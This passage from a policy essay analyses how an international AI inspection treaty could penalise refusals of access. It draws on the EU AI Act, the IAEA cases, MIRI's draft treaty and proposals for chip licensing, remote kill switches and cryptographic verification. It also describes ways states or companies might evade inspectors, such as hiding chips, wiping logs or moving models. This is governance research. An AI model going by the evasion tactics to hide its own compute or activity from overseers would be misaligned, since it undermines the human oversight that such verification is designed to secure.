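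The summer's incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority, according to Constantin. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position is convincing for a model that the company later sells in the EU, because the provider has to assess the model's risks and the test results are evidence of them. It is much weaker for a model that the company never sells. If a developer kept its most capable system for its own use, the Commission might have no right to examine it.

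### Why fining a company is different from penalising a state

A large developer has European customers and usually European offices and bank accounts. The EU's founding treaty makes the Commission's fines enforceable through national courts, though only against "persons other than States". No foreign government can veto the decision to fine, and the IAEA Board has never had a comparable power.

The fine may still not persuade a company to admit inspectors. A company might decide it would rather pay 3% of a year's turnover than reveal what the inspectors would find. It might also stop selling in Europe, although it would lose a large market and remain liable for what it had already done. The threat works best against companies that need European customers, which currently include most of the leading American ones.

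It is harder to deal with a company that refuses because its government told it to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, after a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. A similar order could stop a company from admitting the Commission's evaluators, who would mostly be foreign nationals under American law. The Commission could fine the company, but the fine would not punish the government that gave the order.

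The Act does not cover a government's own secret projects either, because it excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a foreign state refused to let Europeans see such a system, the EU could protest or impose sanctions, but sanctions need the agreement of all its member states. Any sanctions would be a political decision made after the refusal, as in the IAEA cases.

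### What the promises of 2026 are worth

Companies and governments also made several voluntary promises in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. The US and China had agreed to an AI dialogue a few days earlier.

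In November France led a declaration known as the Paris call (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed it and agreed to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

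| Promise | What outsiders gain | If access is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Evaluators working inside the company | Damage to its reputation; perhaps a claim for breach of contract |
| White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) | An outside auditor, alongside internal controls and a board committee | No legal penalty; Trump called the accord "morally binding" |
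| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with no inspections | There is no access to withdraw; either side can stop talking |
| Paris call | Some independent testing and early warnings | No legal penalty |

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with what the Paris call asks for but said it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

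A company that invites evaluators in and later throws them out has to explain itself to customers, staff and governments. American regulators have treated broken privacy promises as deception of customers, and might treat a broken promise to admit evaluators the same way. But these pressures are weakest when a company has a secret worth protecting. Iran's voluntary cooperation with the IAEA is a discouraging precedent, since Iran could end it within days without breaking its safeguards agreement.

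If a company offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can also make them binding under Article 93. If the company breaks them, the July rules allow the Commission to reopen a case it had closed. The commitments could presumably include outside access, although nobody seems to have tried this with the embedded evaluators.

### Proposals for an international body

In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Days later, 20 countries jointly called for stronger oversight, while the United States rejected regulation (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

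Canada has the most definite plan, a "global technology stability board", but has not confirmed that the board will exist. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the board would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. The Financial Stability Board cannot force a bank or a government to do anything, so a close copy of it would not be an inspectorate.

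China has promoted a different organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which held its first summit in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates asked for fair and affordable access to AI. They meant access to the technology for poorer countries, not for inspectors.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight could mean inspectors with a right of entry, or a panel that reads what companies choose to send. According to Uuk, the EU is also pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and hopes that Trump's losses in the November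 elections will make the United States more willing to agree. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a UN conference on governing it in May 2027.

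## What legal consequence would an AI inspection treaty need?

The most detailed enforcement clauses for an AI treaty seem to come from a private research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers expect that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. To prevent that, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and put most AI chips under inspection. Its clauses are useful even to readers who think MIRI is far too pessimistic, because any inspection treaty needs a rule for what happens when inspectors are refused access.

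### What MIRI's draft does about a refusal

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would play a role like the IAEA Secretariat's. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.

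| Article | Situation | Time limit | If the state does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | A developer wants approval for a training run | Before the run starts | The Technical Body may deny the run because it lacks access to the data |
| X | The Council calls a challenge inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours | The article names no consequence |
| XI | One party raises a concern about another | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain | The Council may order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" |
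| XII | Credible evidence of forbidden development | None | Any party may take Protective Actions, from sabotage to military strikes, as a last resort |
| XV | A state withdraws | 12 months' notice | The state remains open to Protective Actions |

Article IV deals with refusal best. A developer that withholds its data can be denied approval without anyone having to prove that it was planning something dangerous. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also both approve the run in writing. But this only helps with declared runs.

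The draft is much weaker for hidden sites. A state that ignores the 24-hour deadline breaks Article X, but the article sets no consequence for this, although it does classify retaliation against whistleblowers as a violation for the Council to deal with. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. That presumption applies only once somebody knows about the development, and refusing access may prevent anyone from finding out.

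The inspected state must also approve the inspection team, but the draft sets no deadline for that approval, or for the Council to decide a dispute after the five days are up. Because the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre. These vetoes make the Council more like the UN Security Council than the IAEA Board, to which Scher and colleagues compare it.

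The Protective Actions are a more serious problem. The draft justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would doubt that it covers a data centre that might produce something dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one, and that spelling out the actions lets the treaty limit their use.

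But their precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025, and inspectors lost access after both. A treaty that makes bombing more likely when a state refuses access also gives that state a reason to hide its chips.

### Penalties in trade and in the machines

Other proposals rely less on force. In 2023 Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting common standards of oversight. Other governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. A country that refused entry to the organisation's auditors would presumably lose its certificate, and customs officers could then apply the penalty without a vote at the United Nations.

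Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, leave sanctions and war out of their scope. They do describe ways to build enforcement into an agreement's technology:

- Chips could need a licence before they run a job, so that the check comes before the computation.
- Hardware could disable itself if someone removed it from its approved setting.
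- States could agree where to put important machines, since a government can seize equipment on its own territory if the agreement collapses.

They also suggest an automatic rule for small data centres in shipping containers. If a container lost contact with the other side for a set number of seconds, its owner would have to bring it in for reinspection. Nobody would need to vote or prove bad faith, so a rule like this would be useful for more than containers.

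*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a related idea, Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. The idea is appealing because chips could give governments something to gain from letting inspectors in, as reactor fuel did under the nuclear treaty.

### Making the refusal itself the breach

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of national AI laws, checks whether a reporting duty specifies a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence. By that test, Article XII.C has recipients and a trigger but no time limit, and it leaves any serious consequence to the Security Council.

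An AI treaty should also make refusing access a breach in itself, whether or not anyone has misused a model. The IAEA Board instead based its findings against Syria and Iran on undeclared nuclear work or material, which a refusal can hide.

The definition of refused access has to cover more than stopping inspectors at the gate. A government can also reject every inspector the treaty body proposes, delay their visas, cut a monitoring link or delete a computer's logs. It can withhold building plans too, as Iran did with the Fordow enrichment plant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adapting the IAEA's design checks to ensure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Withholding the plans needed for those checks should count as refused access.

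Most large AI sites belong to companies, so the treaty must also specify who is responsible when a company refuses access. MIRI's draft makes each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction. This is the right rule, but the state also needs a domestic law that lets officials enter a private building within the deadline. Without one, it could truthfully say that its own courts had forbidden entry. The United States set a precedent in 1998, when it passed a law to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

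Inspectors may sometimes demand more than they need. The fairest remedy is to let them in and challenge the demand afterwards before a tribunal that can order compensation and make them delete whatever they should not have collected.

### A deadline, and a finding nobody can veto

The IAEA Board has no deadline for reporting a violation, and its governors used that freedom to delay reporting Iran for 454 days. MIRI's draft sets a deadline at the start of a dispute but not at the end. The final deadline matters most, because a state that has already refused access loses nothing by waiting.

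The IAEA handles voting better, because no state on its Board has a veto. MIRI's treaty could bar an accused state from voting on its own case, but in a council of two this would leave that state's main rival to decide alone. A larger council would be fairer. The treaty could let the process go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections.

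It helps to ask only whether inspectors entered by the deadline. The head of the inspectorate would certify the answer, and governments would not have to agree on what was inside. They may still vote to protect an ally, but an ally is harder to defend if the record shows when and where inspectors were refused entry.

### Penalties that need no Security Council vote

The Security Council took years to penalise North Korea and never penalised Syria. An AI treaty whose final enforcement step was a report to the Council would have the same weakness.

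States can avoid needing the Security Council's permission for penalties by agreeing to them when they join the treaty. A member that has agreed to lose chips, licences or market access if it refuses an inspection can hardly object later that the Council didn't approve. But consenting to a trade penalty does not authorise an attack.

The penalties should start small, because snapback was too large to use over one or two buildings. An AI treaty could begin by suspending the operating licence of the site where inspectors were refused access. If the refusal continued, members would stop supplying chips to the operator, then to the whole country, and finally bar the country's AI services from their markets.

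AI chips suit this approach better than oil does, because few companies make them and fewer governments would have to cooperate. But stopping new deliveries doesn't affect the chips a country already has. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone. A country with a large stock could keep training for years, so a penalty that works quickly has to affect the chips already installed.

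Members would also have to put the penalties into their own laws beforehand. The EU can already fine a model provider for refusing access, but most governments would need new powers before they could cut off a data centre's supplies on a treaty body's instructions.

### Leaving the treaty and coming back

As North Korea showed, an AI treaty needs duties that continue after withdrawal. At the least, a case that began before a state gave notice of withdrawal should continue, and chips the state acquired as a member should stay under inspection.

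MIRI's draft goes further by requiring a departing state to hand over or disable all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment during the 12-month notice period. A government that has just decided to leave seems very unlikely to do this. Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they leave out of the draft: switches that let each side shut down the other's clusters, chips that need continuing approval from several countries, and data centres in third countries.

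In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. He reasons that a country outside the treaty could catch up while a member waited to leave, and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. His concern is reasonable, but a short notice period also lets a state that has just refused inspectors leave sooner. The treaty could keep the short period but stop it from expiring while a refusal remained unresolved.

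A state also needs a way to end the penalty. Iraq had none, and Article XII.C does not provide one. MIRI's draft requires Protective Actions to stop when the threat is gone, but its Article XI has no such rule for sanctions or confiscated chips. A better clause would restore the state's rights within a few days of the inspectors certifying full access, unless the council voted to continue the penalty.

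Letting inspectors in after a refusal cannot be enough, though. A state could bar them for two weeks, train a forbidden model and then readmit them. Separating plutonium leaves tonnes of waste that inspectors may find years later, but a company can copy a finished model to another building and wipe the original computers.

The treaty should therefore require a full account of what the chips did while inspectors were refused access. If the state cannot provide one, the inspectors should assume that the chips ran at full capacity. For 10,000 H100s over 14 days, that is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twelve times the limit in MIRI's draft. This assumption would stop a state from gaining by destroying its records, though it would not prove that anyone trained a forbidden model.

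### Secrets and sites under attack

North Korea and Syria both said that the sites inspectors wanted to see were military, and AI companies will say that theirs contain trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, which would spare many companies, although a state could respond by spreading its chips among smaller sites.

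Harack and colleagues describe a technical way to check a computation without showing it to a rival:

1. While the data centre works, trusted hardware produces "cryptographic commitments", short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. The operator later loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. The codes show whether it is the same data.
3. The other side's tests run on the data inside that centre, and only the results come out.
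4. The neutral centre deletes the data.

If this worked, secrecy could justify choosing a particular method of inspection, but not refusing inspection altogether. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. But nobody has built the complete system, and the Oxford study warns that no civilian AI data centre is thought secure against a capable state's hackers. Until that changes, inspectors will have to rely on managed access, as nuclear inspectors do.

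Iran's case shows that an AI inspection treaty would need a separate rule for war. Inspectors cannot enter a building while aircraft are bombing it, so an attack should suspend visits to that site. Visits to other sites should continue, and the state should still have to report where the chips are and what they are running. The suspension should expire after a short period unless the inspectorate agrees that the danger continues.

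A government might still fear that inspectors would reveal the location of its data centres to an enemy. The Oxford study's containers address this fear. Both sides would check the equipment, seal it and install monitoring, and the owner could then move it to a secret place while the monitoring continued. The study calls the idea highly speculative, partly because an adversary might work out the location by setting off an electromagnetic pulse and timing the sensors' reactions.

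The treaty should also forbid members from attacking sites under inspection, because states with powerful enemies will have less reason to accept inspection if it offers no protection. MIRI would presumably object that the ban removes the last resort against a dangerous project.

### A closed data centre, at two speeds

Ruritania, the imaginary country with the locked army depot, has now joined an AI treaty. It has a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. On Monday 4 January 2027, guards turn the inspectors away.

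The first scenario assumes that the treaty copies Article XII.C. The IAEA Board took about six years to go from Iran's first failures to cooperate in 2019 to the finding of 2025. Assuming that delay here would be unfair, so the treaty's board makes its finding in 51 days, as the IAEA Board did with North Korea. After the finding, it slows to the pace of the Iran case. The other procedure takes its first two deadlines from MIRI's draft, and its two-week limit for a finding is illustrative.

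| Step | Article XII.C at Iran's pace | Fixed deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Ruritania refuses access | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| The refusal becomes a breach | Open to argument | 5 January 2027 |
| Ruritania must explain itself | No deadline | 9 January 2027 |
| Finding | 24 February 2027 | 18 January 2027, unless a large majority stops it |
| Report to the Security Council | 23 May 2028 | Not needed |
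| Penalty | None by 12 August 2028 | Site licence suspended on 5 January; chip deliveries stop on 18 January |

The slower column ends 81 days after the report because the Security Council had gone that long without adopting anything on Iran by 29 November 2026.

According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, a leading model holds its lead for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would have changed about ten times before the Board reported Ruritania. By then, any advantage Ruritania wanted to protect would probably be worthless, and so would much of what inspectors could learn from the model. With fixed deadlines, the finding would come well within seven weeks.

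Even two weeks may be too long. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need roughly 11,700 days to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. Ruritania's 10,000 chips would need 1.2 days. Any cluster with more than about 835 chips could reach the limit in 14 days, and 24 chips could reach it in the 505 days before the report to the Council. These figures assume that the chips run at full rated speed. At half speed, reaching the limit would take twice as long or require twice as many chips.

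Deadlines therefore help most with small clusters and very large training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take Ruritania about 117 days, so the two-week procedure would leave plenty of time to interrupt it. A penalty would come too late to stop a run just over the limit. To prevent one, Ruritania's chips would have to stop working unless inspectors renewed their licence every day. Harack and colleagues think monitoring hardware outside the chips might take only months to deploy, but new mechanisms inside the chips would take several years.

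A system this quick would sometimes punish an innocent operator. If the guards had closed the building because of a fire, the chips would still stop, along with any hospital service that ran on them. The treaty would need an emergency exception to keep essential services running under remote monitoring. The risk of punishing innocent operators is also one reason to keep the first penalty easy to reverse.

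### If the United States or China refuses

Ruritania is an easy case because it needs other countries' chips. The United States and China have most of the advanced AI, and both have vetoes on the Security Council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) concludes from the nuclear cases that powerful states can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI governance prevent this. But the United States and China would probably reject a treaty that gave them no veto.

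MIRI's draft treaty gives some states a veto, so its formal penalties would reach only the others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal too, but its main aim was to stop more states from getting the bomb. With AI, the exempt states would be the most likely to build the dangerous systems. Finke expects that great powers would have little material reason to comply with a treaty unless hardware let states halt each other's development. The main deterrent would be damage to their reputations, which did not stop North Korea.

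*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that if leaders understood that a race to superintelligence endangered the winner as well as the loser, each would want to stop as long as the other did, and the treaty would need little enforcement. That may be true, but each would still have to know that the other had stopped. A refusal would be alarming because a wrong guess would be so dangerous for either side. The argument also depends on a shared fear that does not yet exist. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their draft in July 2026, they still conceded that governments lacked the political will for it.

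Mutual control of the hardware is a better answer. If a large cluster needed both American and Chinese approval to run, either country could respond to a refused inspection by withholding its approval, so a veto would stop the training rather than block the penalty. But each government would be giving its main rival the power to damage its economy. Neither is likely to accept this for all its chips, though they might for a few very large training sites.

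Without such a switch, the remaining penalty is reciprocity. If China closed a site to inspectors, the United States would no longer have to observe the limits, and vice versa. This penalty needs no vote, and both governments would believe the threat. But carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop, so it deters only a government that fears the race more than it hopes to win.

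MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud services could hold back countries that don't join. This is convincing for most countries but much less so for the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it relies on American military support and is very unlikely to cut off the United States. American export controls already restrict China's chip supply, so China has less to lose and a strong reason to make its own chips.

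Automatic penalties might keep smaller states away too, but those states would have more to gain by joining. Under MIRI's draft, only members may have large numbers of AI chips. A government that needs the chips for its hospitals and businesses may accept a strict rule on access, particularly if the first penalty affects only one building. This incentive depends on the coalition controlling the chip supply, so it weakens as more countries learn to make chips.

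A majority on the governing board could also misuse inspections for political ends, ordering them to slow a competitor or steal from it. Iran's complaint that the 2025 finding helped its attackers would make other governments wary. Narrow findings and a limit on inspections reduce this risk. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Politics would still affect which country is inspected, so a state that thinks a request is abusive needs a quick appeal after the visit.

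The requirements would not all fail together if either great power stayed out or insisted on a veto.

| Requirement | If the United States or China stays out or keeps a veto |
|---|---|
| Refusal is a breach | Holds for members, but not for a state that never joined |
| Fixed deadlines | Hold for requests and replies, but a veto can empty the last one |
| A finding no state can block | Fails for the state with the veto and probably for its allies |
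| Loss of chips, licences or market access | Largely fails against the United States and partly against China; still works against most others |
| Duties after withdrawal | Fail unless other states can disable the chips or hold them abroad |
| A way back to good standing | Holds, but means little to a state that faces no penalty |
| Rules for secrets and attacks | Can hold if the two countries agree on them directly |

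The last row is the most practical place for the two governments to start. They could test private methods of checking computations at one site in each country before either accepted a penalty. MIRI's staged plan similarly starts with sharing information and testing verification, and adds binding limits later.
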